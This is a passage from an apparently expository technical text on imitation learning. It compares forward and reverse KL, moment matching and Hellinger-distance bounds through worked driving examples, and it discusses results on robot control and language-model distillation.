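Among imitators with the driver's mean and variance, the maximum-entropy rule selects the wide bell curve, which hits the tree in 26% of its passes. The curve's entropy exceeds the driver's by 1.11 nats, which is also its forward KL.

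Suppose F also contains the indicator for being within 1 meter of the tree's middle, and the policy class is large enough to match it. The maximum-entropy imitator is then a bell curve with almost all of the probability within that 1 meter removed. It crashes no more often than she does. But F has no feature for near misses, so the imitator passes between 1 and 2 meters from the tree's middle 38% of the time, compared with 2.3% for her.

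Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, recall a game-theoretic argument for the maximum-entropy rule. If an adversary can choose the true distribution from all those with the known averages, predicting with the maximum-entropy distribution gives the smallest expected log loss. That is a good reason to use this distribution to predict what a driver will do. But an imitator that samples its actions from it does things she never does, because her averages don't exclude them.

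Prediction was the original use. Ziebart and colleagues recorded 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh for 12 weeks and described each route by 22 numbers, such as the miles on interstates and the number of hard left turns. On 7,403 trips kept out of training, the model's most likely route shared 79% of its length with the route the driver took, compared with 72% for a model that always predicted the fastest route. For 53% of trips, the first model's overlap was at least 90%. Even a perfect model would miss some routes, because drivers don't always choose the same one.

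The weights θ can also be read as a reward. Maximizing entropy under the constraint that the averages match has the *dual* problem

minimize over θ, maximize over q: entropy(q) + θ·(E_q f − E_p f)

For fixed θ, finding the best q is a reinforcement-learning problem with reward θ·f and a bonus for randomness. Training then lowers the weight on anything the imitator does more than the human and raises it on anything the imitator does less. At the solution, the imitator that maximizes θ·f plus the bonus matches the human's averages. Learning a reward from demonstrations is called *inverse reinforcement learning*.

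In the game, θ·f is the adversary's function. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, show that this correspondence is general. Costs, which are negative rewards, are the dual variables of a problem that matches how often human and imitator visit each situation–action pair. Their own method, GAIL, trains a classifier as the adversary. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) restates their result that GAIL minimizes a Jensen–Shannon divergence between these visit frequencies, minus a multiple of the entropy. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is an f-divergence built from the KL of each distribution to their average, so an adversarial method need not use an integral probability metric.

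Over many steps, the resulting policy depends on which randomness the entropy includes. Gleave and Toyer warn that maximizing the entropy of whole trajectories favors actions with uncertain and possibly risky outcomes. Suppose a policy chooses between a dry road with one outcome and an icy road with two equally likely outcomes, and F contains nothing that distinguishes the roads. Maximizing trajectory entropy makes the policy choose the icy road two thirds of the time. *Causal entropy* includes only the randomness in the policy's own choices, so maximizing it gives each road a probability of one half.

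### Reward, action value and compounding mistakes

In tasks with many steps, the designer must also decide whether to measure the averages over situations the human reaches or situations the imitator reaches. Swamy and colleagues classify imitation methods by this choice and by what the averaged functions represent. Because the task's true reward is unknown, the moment class should contain every plausible candidate for it.

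*Reward moments* use a function f that scores one step at a time. The adversary compares the average of f over the imitator's whole trajectories with its average over the human's, which requires letting the imitator act in a simulator or in the world.

*Action-value moments* score an action by all the reward that would follow it. Off-policy methods for matching them compare the action the imitator would take in each recorded situation with the one the human took. They need only the recordings, and Swamy and colleagues place behavior cloning among them. On-policy methods, such as DAgger, make the same comparison in situations the imitator reaches, so they need a person to say what she would have done there.

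Let ε be the average gap per step that remains after training, with every function scaled to about the same size, and let H be the number of steps. A *recoverability constant*, R, bounds how much difference a single action can make to the total reward, relative to the human's usual choice, if the human acts from then on. (Swamy and colleagues write T for the number of steps and H for this constant.) With rewards between −1 and 1 per step, the imitator's total reward can fall short of the human's by at most the following order:

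| Functions matched | Situations | What training needs | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Imitator's and human's | Recordings and trial runs | εH |
| Action value | Human's | Recordings | εH² |
| Action value | Imitator's | Trial runs and a human to consult | εRH |

The difference comes from the size of the functions. A reward function covers one step, so a gap of ε at each of H steps adds up to εH. An action-value function may have to cover all the remaining steps, because one action can affect everything after it. Its values can therefore be H times as large, and if it is scaled down to the range of a reward function, a gap of ε in the scaled version is a gap of εH in the original. Over H steps, this adds up to εH². If the human can always recover quickly, the effect of one action is at most R, and the total falls to εHR.

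An example adapted from Swamy and colleagues illustrates the bounds. A driver follows a cliff road for 100 steps and, after going over the edge, loses one point at every remaining step. The human never goes over. Suppose the imitator goes over with 10% probability at the first step and drives perfectly otherwise. Averaged over the situations the human encounters, it errs 0.1% of the time, because it errs 10% of the time at one step in 100. Yet it loses about 10 points per drive on average, which is εH² for ε = 0.001 and H = 100.

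With reward moments, the adversary can use the function "the car is at the bottom of the cliff", averaged over the imitator's own drives, which gives a gap of about 10%. To reduce the gap to 0.1%, the imitator must go over the cliff in only about one drive in a thousand. It then loses an average of 0.1 points per drive, or εH.

If a soft verge replaces the cliff and the driver gets back from it within two steps, R is about 2, and the on-policy bound is of order 0.2 points. At the cliff itself, R is as large as H because not even the human can climb back, so the on-policy bound is of order εH², no better than the one for behavior cloning. An imitator with a 0.1% chance of going over at every step loses about 4.8 points per drive, whatever method trained it, which is consistent with the bounds. The reward gap is about 4.8% because the car spends that share of an average drive at the bottom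 of the cliff. To reduce the gap to 0.1%, the imitator's chance of going over would have to fall to about 0.002% per step.

Reward matching can also require a lot of computation. Swamy and colleagues describe a task that branches at every step, where the learner may have to search every sequence of actions. With two actions and 100 steps, there are 2¹⁰⁰ sequences, or about 10³⁰. A learner that only has to choose an action in each of 100 given situations considers 200 options.

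### When no policy matches every moment

Swamy and colleagues derive these guarantees on the shortfall in reward assuming that the human policy is in the imitator's policy class, so the smallest possible gap is zero. If the human policy is outside the class, training can reduce the gap ε only to the smallest worst-case value that any policy in the class achieves. The guarantees still bound the shortfall for a given ε.

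Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification*, define the best available policy as the one with the smallest worst-case difference in reward from the human. They give the example of a humanoid robot that cannot jump high enough to dunk a basketball as a person does, and say one would hope it learns a layup instead. A moment class that includes only whether the ball goes in would allow the layup, because the robot would score like the person despite moving quite differently.

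They also prove that limited data is enough to find a nearly best policy when the policy class is finite and the dynamics are known. Their algorithm's shortfall is at most 3/(1 − γ) times the smallest total variation distance between the human's visiting frequencies and those of any available policy, plus a sampling error. Here γ is the discount factor, and 1/(1 − γ) acts as the length of the task. With γ = 0.99 and a smallest distance of 0.02, the bound is 6 points out of a possible 100, before sampling error. But the algorithm compares every pair of policies, which is impractical for neural networks. A lower bound they cite shows that, without further assumptions, some tasks require a number of queries proportional to the number of policies in the class.

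Swamy (2021), in *A unifying, game-theoretic framework for imitation learning*, argues that a designer who doesn't know which divergence to use can minimize all of them by minimizing the worst one. This is right when every gap can reach zero together, but otherwise lowering the largest gap may raise the others.

Suppose the imitator is a single bell curve with a standard deviation fixed at 0.5 meters, and F contains two indicators, "within 1 meter of the tree's middle" and "passes on the left". An imitator that keeps 3 meters to the right matches the driver's crash frequency, but its gap on the left-hand indicator is 50 percentage points. The smallest worst gap such a curve can achieve is 48 points. A curve centered about 1 meter to the right achieves it, hitting the tree in 48% of its passes and passing left of the middle in about 2%.

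Weighting the crash indicator ten times as heavily moves the center out to 1.8 meters. The imitator still crashes 5% of the time, and its worst gap falls from 50 points to 49.99. Since only the largest gap counts, the gaps on the other functions can grow until they reach it without changing the objective.

Including the sum of two gaps in F would remove this failure, because the adversary could then penalize crashes and missing left turns at once. The total variation class contains all such combinations, and under it the imitator that keeps to the right scores 1.00, better than the wide bell curve's 1.28. But doubling the right-hand imitator's standard deviation to 1 meter leaves its score at 1.00 to three digits, while its crash frequency rises to 2.3%, about 700 times the driver's. An imitator that never goes left must put half its probability somewhere else, and its total variation score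 is the same whether that half lands beside the tree or in it.

Moment matching therefore preserves a minority behavior only if dropping it changes the average of some function in F and that change affects the largest gap. Suppose F contains a separate indicator for each of several routes, and the policy class forces a gap of at least 5 points on one of them. The imitator can then drop a route that the human takes 2% of the time without changing its score.

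Sometimes the designer deliberately chooses moments that don't measure part of the behavior. Swamy and colleagues simulated an operator teaching a drone to fly through a forest. She swerved around trees in many different ways and cared only about getting through. A drone trained with DAgger to match her average action flew into the first tree it met. The researchers then gave the adversary two signals, a warning of an imminent crash and the absolute size of the change in heading. The operator made large turns whenever the warning was on, so the drone learned to swerve, and over ten runs in one forest layout it got much farther than the DAgger drone. Absolute size doesn't distinguish left turns from right turns, so a drone that always swerved right could match her average turn size just as well.

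## What can be learned from a finite set of human demonstrations

Recorded drives are enough to minimize forward KL, but minimizing reverse KL also requires knowing how likely the human would be to take the actions the imitator chose. People can't supply that probability. A driver can say what she would do at a given tree, but she can't say that she would cut across the verge once in 50,000 passes.

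Suppose an imitator cuts across the verge in 5% of its passes, and none of 100 recorded passes shows the driver doing so. Her true rate may be zero, but it may also be as high as 3%, since at that rate there is still about a one in twenty chance that 100 passes would include no cut. If the imitator and the driver otherwise behave alike, the forward KL is between 0.005 and 0.051 nats, and the reverse KL is between 0.006 nats and infinity.

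A finite sample can also fail to reveal that forward KL is infinite. If the human does something once in 1,000 passes and the imitator never does it, forward KL is infinite, but about 90% of samples of 100 passes contain no example of the act. Rohatgi and colleagues note more generally that, without some bound on the probabilities, no method can guarantee a small KL from samples for every policy class, even when the class contains the human policy.

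### Estimating the ratio with a classifier

One way around the missing probabilities is the classifier that AIRL uses, whose log-odds estimate ln(q/p). It rests on a formula for reverse KL as a maximum over functions g:

KL(q‖p) = max over g of { E_q g − E_p exp(g) + 1 }

Both averages need only samples, and the best g is ln(q/p). Ke and colleagues warn that if the classifier can't express that function, the result is only a lower bound on the divergence. Training then minimizes an estimate that may already be far too low. For example, suppose g is a linear function of the car's position. The driver and the wide bell curve both have an average position of zero, so g has the same average under both. The estimate is therefore zero, although the true reverse KL is 5.76 nats.

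They also warn that the ratio can be unbounded. Where the human never goes, the best g is infinite, which no real classifier can output. With little data, a very flexible classifier has the opposite problem. Recorded positions never repeat exactly, so it can memorize the driver's 100 positions and label everything else as the imitator's. Its estimate on those samples then grows without limit, even for a perfect imitator.

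Forward KL has a similar formula:

KL(p‖q) = max over g of { E_p g − E_q exp(g − 1) }

Only the last term contains an average over the imitator's behavior, so a naive adversarial method would reward the imitator with exp(g − 1). At the best g, 1 + ln(p/q), this reward equals p/q. Ghasemipour and colleagues point out that the average reward is then E_q[p/q] = Σ p = 1 for every imitator, so it gives no training signal.

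That conclusion depends on updating the classifier continuously. When the human goes left half the time and the imitator goes left 90% of the time, the rewards are 0.56 for left and 5 for right, which average 1 over the imitator's choices. If training freezes these rewards and the imitator shifts to 80% left, the average rises to 1.44. The slope with frozen rewards is the same as the slope of behavior cloning, which can be computed from the recordings without a classifier or any trial runs. Training on frozen rewards also works only in small steps, because the best response to them is to go right every time.

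### A model standing in for the human

The other workaround is to fit a model p̂ to the recordings and use its probabilities in place of the human's. On-policy distillation does this whenever the teacher is a language model and the developer actually cares about how people write. p̂ can be much larger than the imitator, and it assigns a probability to any act in any situation.

The true reverse KL differs from the measured one by a single term:

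KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖p̂) + E_q ln(p̂/p)

The last term is the average, over what the imitator does, of how much the stand-in overstates the human's probability on a log scale. Fitting the stand-in by maximum likelihood controls a different quantity, E_p ln(p/p̂), which averages over what the human does. The stand-in can therefore be badly wrong about things the human rarely does, with almost no effect on this second average.

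The two-humped model with a standard deviation of 0.7 meters is a good stand-in for the driver by most measures, since its forward KL from her is only 0.09 nats. A single bell curve that minimizes reverse KL to this stand-in covers one route, with the same standard deviation of 0.7 meters. Its reverse KL measured against the stand-in is 0.69 nats, which comes from dropping the other route, while its true reverse KL from the driver is 0.84 nats. Like the stand-in, it hits the tree nearly 70 times as often as she does. Reverse KL would have ruled out much of that added behavior if her own probabilities had been available, but minimizing it against the stand-in does not correct the stand-in's errors.

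### How close to the best available policy

Whatever the divergence, the question for finite data is how near training can get to the best policy in the class. Researchers usually answer with an *oracle bound*, so called because it compares the trained imitator with the one that an oracle who knew p would pick. For a distance D from the human, a class of N policies and n recorded trajectories, it has the form

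D(trained imitator) ≤ C_app × (smallest D in the class) + C_est × ln(N/δ)/n

and holds with probability at least 1 − δ. With a million policies, δ = 1% and 10,000 recordings, ln(N/δ)/n is 0.0018. If C_app is 100, however, the bound permits an error 100 times that of the best available policy even after unlimited data. (Neural networks form infinite classes, for which theorists replace N with a count of policies that differ noticeably.)

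"Best" means best as measured by D. Behavior cloning with a single bell curve of adjustable width can have C_app = 1 for forward KL and still converge to the imitator that drives into the tree in a quarter of its passes.

Rohatgi and colleagues measure error by the squared *Hellinger distance*,

D_H²(p, q) = Σ (√p − √q)²

which runs from 0 for identical policies to 2 for policies that share no behavior. It is the same in both directions and never infinite. An imitator that spends 5% of its time on acts the human never takes scores 0.051, and so does one that drops acts that make up 5% of human behavior. So the Hellinger distance treats added and dropped behavior alike, and applies the mild penalty to both.

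This mildness makes learning easier. Rohatgi and colleagues prove a bound with constant C_app and C_est that places no condition on the probabilities and uses nothing but recordings. Their method, taken from the statistics literature, compares every candidate q with every rival q′. For each recorded trajectory it computes the ratio x between the probabilities that q and q′ give to it, and converts the ratio to a score:

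τ(x) = (√(1/x) − 1) / (√(1/x) + 1)

The method adds up these scores over all recordings and picks the candidate that does best against its strongest rival. If q makes a recorded drive 100 times less likely than q′, the score is 0.82, compared with 4.6 under the usual −ln x. If q makes the drive a trillion times less likely, the score is still just under 1, compared with 27.6, so a single strange recording can't rule out an otherwise good candidate. But the score depends on whole trajectories, and the method has to search over pairs of policies, which is impractical for large models.

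### Where the length of the task enters

Behavior cloning is practical, but its Hellinger guarantee is much weaker. Suppose that at every step, the human's probability of taking her action is at most e^G times the probability each candidate gives it. Rohatgi and colleagues then obtain a C_app of order HG, where H is the number of steps, by adding a stage that trains on separate parts of the data and compares the results. If the human's probability is at most 10 times the candidate's at each of 100 steps, HG is about 230.

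An example shows where the factor comes from. Suppose a drive has 1,000 steps, 1% of drives take place in fog, and the driver's steering angle has a standard deviation of 5 degrees. One imitator steers exactly as she does in clear weather but is off by 7 degrees at every step in fog. Another is off by two thirds of a degree at every step in all weather.

| Imitator | Forward KL | Squared Hellinger distance |
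|---|---|---|
| Off by 7 degrees, only in fog | 10 nats | 0.02 |
| Off by 0.67 degrees, always | 9 nats | 1.79 |

With enough data, behavior cloning selects the imitator that is always slightly off, even though its squared Hellinger distance from the driver is about 90 times that of the other imitator. Forward KL adds up the errors of a foggy drive without limit, whereas the squared Hellinger distance for that drive can't exceed 2. The small, constant error brings the squared Hellinger distance nearly to its maximum because an observer who sees 1,000 steps could tell the imitator from the driver quite reliably. Still, many people would rather ride with the imitator that is always slightly off.

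Xu and colleagues therefore call the factor H an artifact of the metric. Under the same condition on the candidates, they prove that behavior cloning has a constant C_app if forward KL also measures the error. The dependence on task length then moves to C_est, which is of order HG, and they prove that no method can avoid growth in proportion to H in that term. They prefer to have the dependence in C_est because more data can offset it. Their argument is convincing if the goal is a small forward KL. It doesn't help someone who cares about the Hellinger distance, because the bad choice in the fog example remains bad by that measure.

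Rohatgi and colleagues also prove that no method that fits one step at a time can avoid the factor H, even if it knows the human policy exactly. But in the construction they use for this more general result, the best policy's squared Hellinger distance is 2^−H. For 100 steps that is about 10^−30, so a hundredfold increase would make no practical difference. Their examples for behavior cloning itself have errors of ordinary size. Methods that use whole trajectories can avoid the factor in principle, but under a standard assumption from cryptography, no efficient algorithm can reduce it to a constant for simple linear models of sequences.

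For reverse KL, the bound comes from Liu, Wei and Zimmert (2026), in *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation*. They consider a learner that observes a teacher's action probabilities. Let K be the sum of the step-by-step reverse KLs along one trajectory. They assume that for every candidate

E_q[K²] ≤ B × E_q[K]

so trajectories on which K is much larger than B contribute little to the average. Both C_app and C_est are then of order B. They also prove that C_est can't have a smaller order, and that any learner with a C_est of order B must accept a C_app of order B too. Their proof uses a rare situation in which every candidate makes a small unavoidable error and all but one make a second, much larger one. The learner meets the situation too seldom to find out which candidate is the exception. A slower learner might get closer to the best policy, which this result doesn't exclude.

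The bound does not contain H, but Liu and colleagues warn that B may grow with H. If no candidate takes any act more than e^G times as often as the human at any step, B can be as large as HG, which is again 230 in the example with 100 steps and a ratio of 10. If the best available policy has a reverse KL of 0.01 nats, the bound is then 2.3 nats, even with unlimited data and ignoring constants.

| Result | Distance and method | C_app | C_est | Who must cover whom |
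|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rohatgi and colleagues | Squared Hellinger, comparing pairs of policies | constant | constant | no condition |
| Rohatgi and colleagues | Squared Hellinger, behavior cloning | order HG | constant, plus a term in G | every candidate covers the human |
| Xu and colleagues | Forward KL, behavior cloning | constant | order HG | every candidate covers the human |
| Liu and colleagues | Reverse KL, clipped losses | order B | order B | the human covers every candidate |

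A candidate covers the human if it gives reasonable probability to everything she does, and the human covers a candidate if she sometimes does each thing it does. The result for each KL divergence thus assumes that no candidate makes the error for which that divergence is infinite. A class that contains the narrow bell curve to the right of the tree barely satisfies the condition for forward KL, because that imitator practically never goes left and G would have to exceed 70. Liu and colleagues consider their condition more natural, since a small student may keep to part of what its teacher does. That is reasonable for such students, but less so for a class that contains the wide bell curve, which hits the tree 8,000 times as often as the driver.

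### Why past drives can keep a bad imitator in place

Liu and colleagues construct a task with two steps and two candidate imitators in which a seemingly natural procedure for reverse KL fails. The procedure lets the current imitator act, scores every candidate in the situations that come up, and continues with the best one. It seems natural because reverse KL averages over the situations that the imitator itself reaches. The task has an adjustable parameter λ, set here to 10, and can be described as a driving problem.

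Each drive starts at junction A or junction B with equal probability, and the driver can turn off or go straight on. Turning off at A leads to a mountain track, where she can drive fast or slowly. Every other choice leads to an ordinary road, where both imitators behave exactly as she does.

| | Turns off at A | Turns off at B | Drives fast on the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1 in 22,000 | 1 in 22,000 | 4 in 10¹⁸ |
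| Good imitator | 1 in 22,000 | 2 in a billion | almost always |
| Bad imitator | almost always | 1 in 22,000 | 4 in 10¹⁸ |

The good imitator drives recklessly on the track but hardly ever goes there. Its behavior there differs from the human's by 40 nats, but reverse KL weights this difference by how rarely the imitator reaches the track, so its total reverse KL is only 0.0009 nats. The bad imitator differs from the human by 10 nats at junction A, where half its drives begin, so its reverse KL is 5 nats.

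Suppose training starts with the bad imitator. When a drive begins at A, it turns off at the junction and reaches the track. Over the situations on that drive, the bad imitator has a loss of 10 nats, all from the junction, and the good imitator has a loss of 40 nats, all from the track. When a drive begins at B, the bad imitator matches the human exactly and the good one is off by a tiny amount. The bad imitator therefore has the lower loss on both kinds of drive, so training keeps it.

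Only a drive that goes straight on at A would count against the bad imitator, and it produces about one such drive in a billion. The chance of seeing one within 1,000 drives is about one in a million. If training starts from a random imitator, it ends with the bad one about half the time. Liu and colleagues prove that for large enough λ the same failure occurs with forward KL, with mixtures of forward and reverse KL, and with losses capped at a fixed value. This failure resembles DAgger's with the racing driver, where leaving the track put the learner in situations in which it scored well.

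A single recording of the human driving from A is enough for behavior cloning to reject the bad imitator. She goes straight on, which the imitator does there only twice in a billion attempts.

The remedy that Liu and colleagues propose has two parts. They multiply each candidate's loss in a situation by the weight

min{ 1, P(candidate gets this far) / P(current imitator gets this far) }

where "this far" means the exact sequence of events up to that point. The ordinary correction for sampling from the wrong policy would use the ratio alone, which can be enormous when the current imitator rarely gets there. Limiting it to 1 keeps the loss from exploding. They also cap each candidate's total loss on a drive at 1 nat.

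On a drive from A to the track, the cap reduces the good imitator's loss from 40 nats to 1. The weight then reduces it to 0.00005, because the good imitator would have reached the track only once in 22,000 attempts. The bad imitator's loss at the junction becomes 1. The good imitator is now far ahead on this drive, and on drives from B it is behind by only about 0.00005.

The algorithm keeps a probability for every candidate, draws one candidate according to these probabilities for each drive, and then shifts probability toward those with lower losses. With its step size, each drive from A multiplies the odds in favor of the good imitator by e^(1/256). After 1,000 drives, about half of them from A, the odds are roughly 7 to 1, and the algorithm returns the more probable candidate.

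The drawback of capping is that a capped loss scores an error of 1 nat the same as one of 40, and converting it back into the full reverse KL introduces a factor of order B. The algorithm must also track every policy in the class, and it needs the teacher's probabilities for all actions in every situation on each drive. No human can supply those, so the algorithm would need a stand-in to imitate people. Liu and colleagues report no experiments and leave a practical version to future work.

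### Whether recordings of people are enough for reverse KL

Liu and colleagues also prove a bound for learning only from the teacher's trajectories, without letting the imitator act. It requires a stronger condition, a *likelihood-ratio bound*, under which no candidate produces any trajectory more than e^b times as often as the teacher. As they state the result, the learner must also know the probability the teacher assigned to each action it took. These probabilities are easy to record when the teacher is a language model, but data from human demonstrations doesn't include them.

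A combination of published results removes this requirement. Liu and colleagues use the probabilities only to find a policy with a small Hellinger distance from the teacher. The method that compares pairs of policies, from Rohatgi and colleagues, gives the same Hellinger guarantee from bare recordings. The rest of the argument then goes through unchanged. Up to constant factors,

KL(q‖p) ≤ b × D_H²(q, p) ≤ b × [ smallest D_H² + ln(N/δ)/n ] ≤ b × [ smallest reverse KL + ln(N/δ)/n ]

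for the selected policy q. The first inequality holds because a likelihood ratio of at most e^b leaves no room for very large logarithms. The second is the Hellinger oracle bound, and the third holds because the squared Hellinger distance is never larger than the KL.

So with a bound on the likelihood ratio, demonstrations alone are enough, in principle, to learn an imitator whose reverse KL is within a factor of order b of the best available. The opening example had no such bound, so 100 recordings left the reverse KL anywhere between 0.006 nats and infinity. If no action is more than 1,000 times as likely under the imitator as under the driver, an imitator that cuts across the verge in 5% of passes implies that she does so in at least one in 20,000, and the reverse KL can't exceed 0.30 nats.

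The bound is essential here, as another example from Liu and colleagues illustrates. A driver does something ordinary in nearly all her passes, waves another car through once in 400, and practically never flashes her headlights. The class contains two candidates, the driver's own policy and one that swaps the rates of waving and flashing. About 78% of all samples of 100 passes contain only the ordinary act, which gives a learner no reason to choose one candidate over the other. If "practically never" means once in 400 × e⁴⁰⁰ passes, the wrong choice has a reverse KL and, by symmetry, a forward KL of 1 nat. If the ratio between the two rates were at most 1,000, each would be at most about 0.02 nats.

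The condition therefore concerns acts that recordings rarely or never show, so a developer can't verify it by examining more recordings of the same kind. The developer has to build the policy class so that the condition holds.

Recordings can be more informative than a teacher's grades of the imitator's own actions. Suppose the teacher strongly prefers one of 1,000 actions, and the imitator can only ask how likely the teacher was to take an action it has tried. Most answers would only rule out one action, while a demonstration would show the preferred action almost immediately. Liu and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, learning from such grades takes more episodes than learning from demonstrations by a factor of about m/ln(em), where m is the smallest of the number of actions, the number of policies and e^b. For m = 1,000 the factor is over 100, before constants. DAgger avoids this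 problem because the person names the action she would have taken.

### Demonstrators who slip and imitators who fall short

People make mistakes that they wouldn't want copied. In *Behavior Cloning Is Not All You Need* (2026), Sriraman and colleagues consider an expert whose feedback is noisy and compare the learner with a noise-free version of that expert. According to Liu and colleagues' summary, interacting with the noisy expert in this setting has an exponential advantage over learning from recordings.

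A simple case suggests how such an advantage can arise. If a driver slips independently with 10% probability at each of 100 steps, only about one recorded drive in 38,000 is free of slips. A learner that can ask her about the same situation several times will soon find out what she normally does there, and can combine these answers into a drive without slips. This goal differs from staying close to human conduct, because the slips are part of the human policy and an imitator that never slips has dropped some of the driver's behavior.

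Besides its measurements of teachers and students, the language-model study by Zhang, Gai and colleagues contains a theoretical result about experts outside the policy class. When no available policy matches the expert, recordings can lack information that the learner needs, which Liu and colleagues describe as an information bottleneck. This can happen even in a task with only one step, where compounding mistakes can't be the cause.

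Recordings can fail to show which of two imitators is better. Suppose a person gives 1,000 different answers to a question equally often, but the imitator can give only one, and training must choose between one of hers and one she would never give. In about 90% of samples of 100 recorded answers, neither appears, so the recordings provide no basis for the choice. Asking her about the two answers would settle it. The Hellinger bound holds here but doesn't help, because the squared distances are 1.94 and 2.00, which differ by less than the bound's constant factor. The reverse KL is 6.9 nats for her own answer and infinite for the other.

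## Experiments in robot control and language-model distillation

People can't supply the probabilities that reverse KL needs, so researchers often compare the objectives by having one machine imitate another. In robot control, the demonstrator is often a program trained by reinforcement learning, and in language modeling it is usually a larger model. The results therefore apply to human demonstrators only by analogy.

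### A three-way choice, a small grid and simulated robots

Ke and colleagues tested their argument about the tree in 2019, starting with a *bandit*, a task with only one situation. The expert takes action a half the time and action b the other half, and never takes action c. The imitator must be one of three policies. Two of them always take the same action, either a or b. The third is a mixture that takes a with probability 0.28, b with probability 0.28 and c with probability 0.44. These probabilities give the following divergences from the expert, in nats:

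| Policy | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Jensen–Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always a (or always b) | infinite | 0.69 | 0.216 |
| Mixture | 0.58 | infinite | 0.184 |

Ke and colleagues calculated the divergences exactly, so there was no sampling error. Reverse KL selected a constant policy, and forward KL and Jensen–Shannon selected the mixture. The two KL results were inevitable because the alternative had an infinite score in each case. The Jensen–Shannon scores are close, and the constant policies would score better if the mixture took a and b with less than 25% probability each. Ke and colleagues acknowledge that Jensen–Shannon can favor either kind of policy.

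Their second task is a three-by-three grid with an undesirable square in the center, which the expert passes on either side. They compared every available policy. The best policy under reverse KL keeps to one of the expert's routes, while the best under each of the other two divergences heads between the two routes. When they replaced the exact calculation with classifiers and gradient training, the policy trained with reverse KL again kept to one route, and the other two did not.

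Ke and colleagues also found that for the policies that looked best, estimates of forward KL and Jensen–Shannon were often far below the true values. They suspect a sampling problem, because an average over the imitator's actions leaves out anything the imitator never does. In the bandit, forward KL written as such an average is Σ q × (p/q) ln(p/q). For the policy that always takes action a, sampling gives 0.5 ln 0.5, or −0.35 nats, although the true value is infinite and KL can't be negative.

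These small tasks confirm what the formulas imply when the policy class is deliberately built to contain no good match. The larger experiments used MuJoCo, a physics simulator with robots such as a walking humanoid. They don't test the claim about multiple routes, because their demonstrations came from policies trained by reinforcement learning and had only a single mode. They also compared reverse KL with Jensen–Shannon and left out forward KL. Training kept getting stuck, so Ke and colleagues gave the true reward a weight of 20% in the training signal, and the imitator was therefore partly learning the task directly. Rewards were similar for the two methods on three robots and higher for reverse KL on the other three.

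The T-block experiment described earlier had two equally good routes, but diffusion policies trained by an approximation to maximum likelihood nearly always took only one. Training with an objective reputed to cover all the demonstrated behavior can therefore lose half of it in practice.

### Both directions of KL with the same kind of classifier

To separate their two explanations for AIRL's success, Ghasemipour and colleagues built FAIRL, a forward-KL version of AIRL that also matches the situations the expert gets into. Let u be the ratio p/q between how often the expert and the imitator produce a given situation–action pair. A classifier estimates u, and the imitator then receives a reward of

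AIRL: ln u

FAIRL: −u ln u

The average of FAIRL's reward over the imitator's behavior is −Σ q (p/q) ln(p/q), which is minus the forward KL. This average therefore varies with the imitator, unlike the average of the naive reward p/q, which is always 1.

The researchers trained an expert by reinforcement learning for each of four simulated robots and gave the imitators 4, 16 or 32 of its trajectories. They ran every combination with three random seeds. With 4 trajectories, the average rewards were as follows when the imitator always took its preferred action:

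| Method | HalfCheetah | Ant | Walker | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | −62 | 82 | 1,804 | 1,435 |
| AIRL (reverse KL) | 8,043 | 6,024 | 3,979 | 3,393 |
| FAIRL (forward KL) | 7,924 | 6,607 | 4,297 | 3,379 |

FAIRL did about as well as AIRL, and both did far better than behavior cloning. Ghasemipour and colleagues therefore attribute the advantage over behavior cloning to matching the situations the expert encounters. They say their results neither support nor reject the idea that mode-seeking helps, and that a proper test would need experts with multi-modal behavior.

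When the imitators sampled actions from their policies, FAIRL had a higher average score than AIRL in all twelve combinations of robot and data size. With 32 trajectories on Hopper, for example, FAIRL scored 3,415 and AIRL scored 2,524. This may seem surprising, since forward KL has a reputation for producing looser policies. But the researchers say either method can beat the other with enough tuning, so the ranking may not mean much.

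It is also unclear whether FAIRL minimizes forward KL. Its average reward equals the negative forward KL only if the classifier matches the current imitator, but each policy update holds the classifier fixed. Suppose the human goes left half the time and the imitator goes left 90% of the time. With a perfect classifier, FAIRL's reward is 0.33 for left and −8.05 for right, so the update favors going left more often. If the imitator moves to 95% left, its average reward under the old classifier rises from −0.51 to −0.09, while its true forward KL rises from 0.51 to 0.83 nats. Real classifiers give less extreme outputs than perfect ones, and FAIRL did learn its tasks, but its scores are weaker evidence about forward KL than they appear to be.

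Reverse KL can preserve several modes when the policy can express them. Ghasemipour and colleagues demonstrated this by drawing target distributions by hand and using a reverse-KL method to train policies to visit each place as often as the target specified. A policy controlling a point in a plane learned to match complex targets with several modes.

### What a limited student does with its teacher's uncertainty

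Unlike a single bell curve, a language model's output layer can give any probabilities to the next token (a word or part of a word), but the same weights have to serve every context (the text so far). *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* studies this limitation in a toy model, where one matrix of weights turns each context's fixed list of 128 numbers into probabilities for 64 tokens. With enough contexts, the matrix can't fit them all.

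For example, suppose a student can't tell two questions apart and so must give both the same answer probabilities. The teacher answers the first question with A 50% of the time, B 49% and C 1%, and the second with A 50%, B 1% and C 49%.

| | A | B | C | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, first question | 50% | 49% | 1% | 0.74 nats |
| Teacher, second question | 50% | 1% | 49% | 0.74 nats |
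| Student, forward KL | 50% | 25% | 25% | 1.04 nats |
| Student, reverse KL | 78% | 11% | 11% | 0.68 nats |

Forward KL gives the ordinary average of the teacher's two distributions. Reverse KL gives their geometric mean, rescaled to add up to one, which favors the answer to which the teacher gives high probability in both cases. On the first question, reverse KL reduces the added behavior but doesn't remove it. The reverse-KL student gives answer C 11 times as often as the teacher, compared with 25 times for the forward-KL student.

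Reverse KL can make a student more random than its teacher even when the teacher's choices are far from uniform. If the teacher answers yes 90% of the time to one question and 10% of the time to another, a student that cannot tell the two questions apart answers yes half the time under either forward or reverse KL. Its entropy is 0.69 nats, compared with the teacher's 0.33. Reverse KL also increased entropy in the toy model once there were too many contexts to fit.

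Forward KL is more predictable. At a minimum of forward KL, averaged over contexts,

entropy of student = entropy of teacher + forward KL

In the example with answers A, B and C, this is 1.04 = 0.74 + 0.30. The proof uses the model's *logits*, the scores z from which it computes probabilities in proportion to exp(z). Scaling up the last layer of weights multiplies every logit by the same factor, 1 + c. The derivative of the average of −ln q over the teacher's choices, taken at c = 0, is

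E_q z − E_p z

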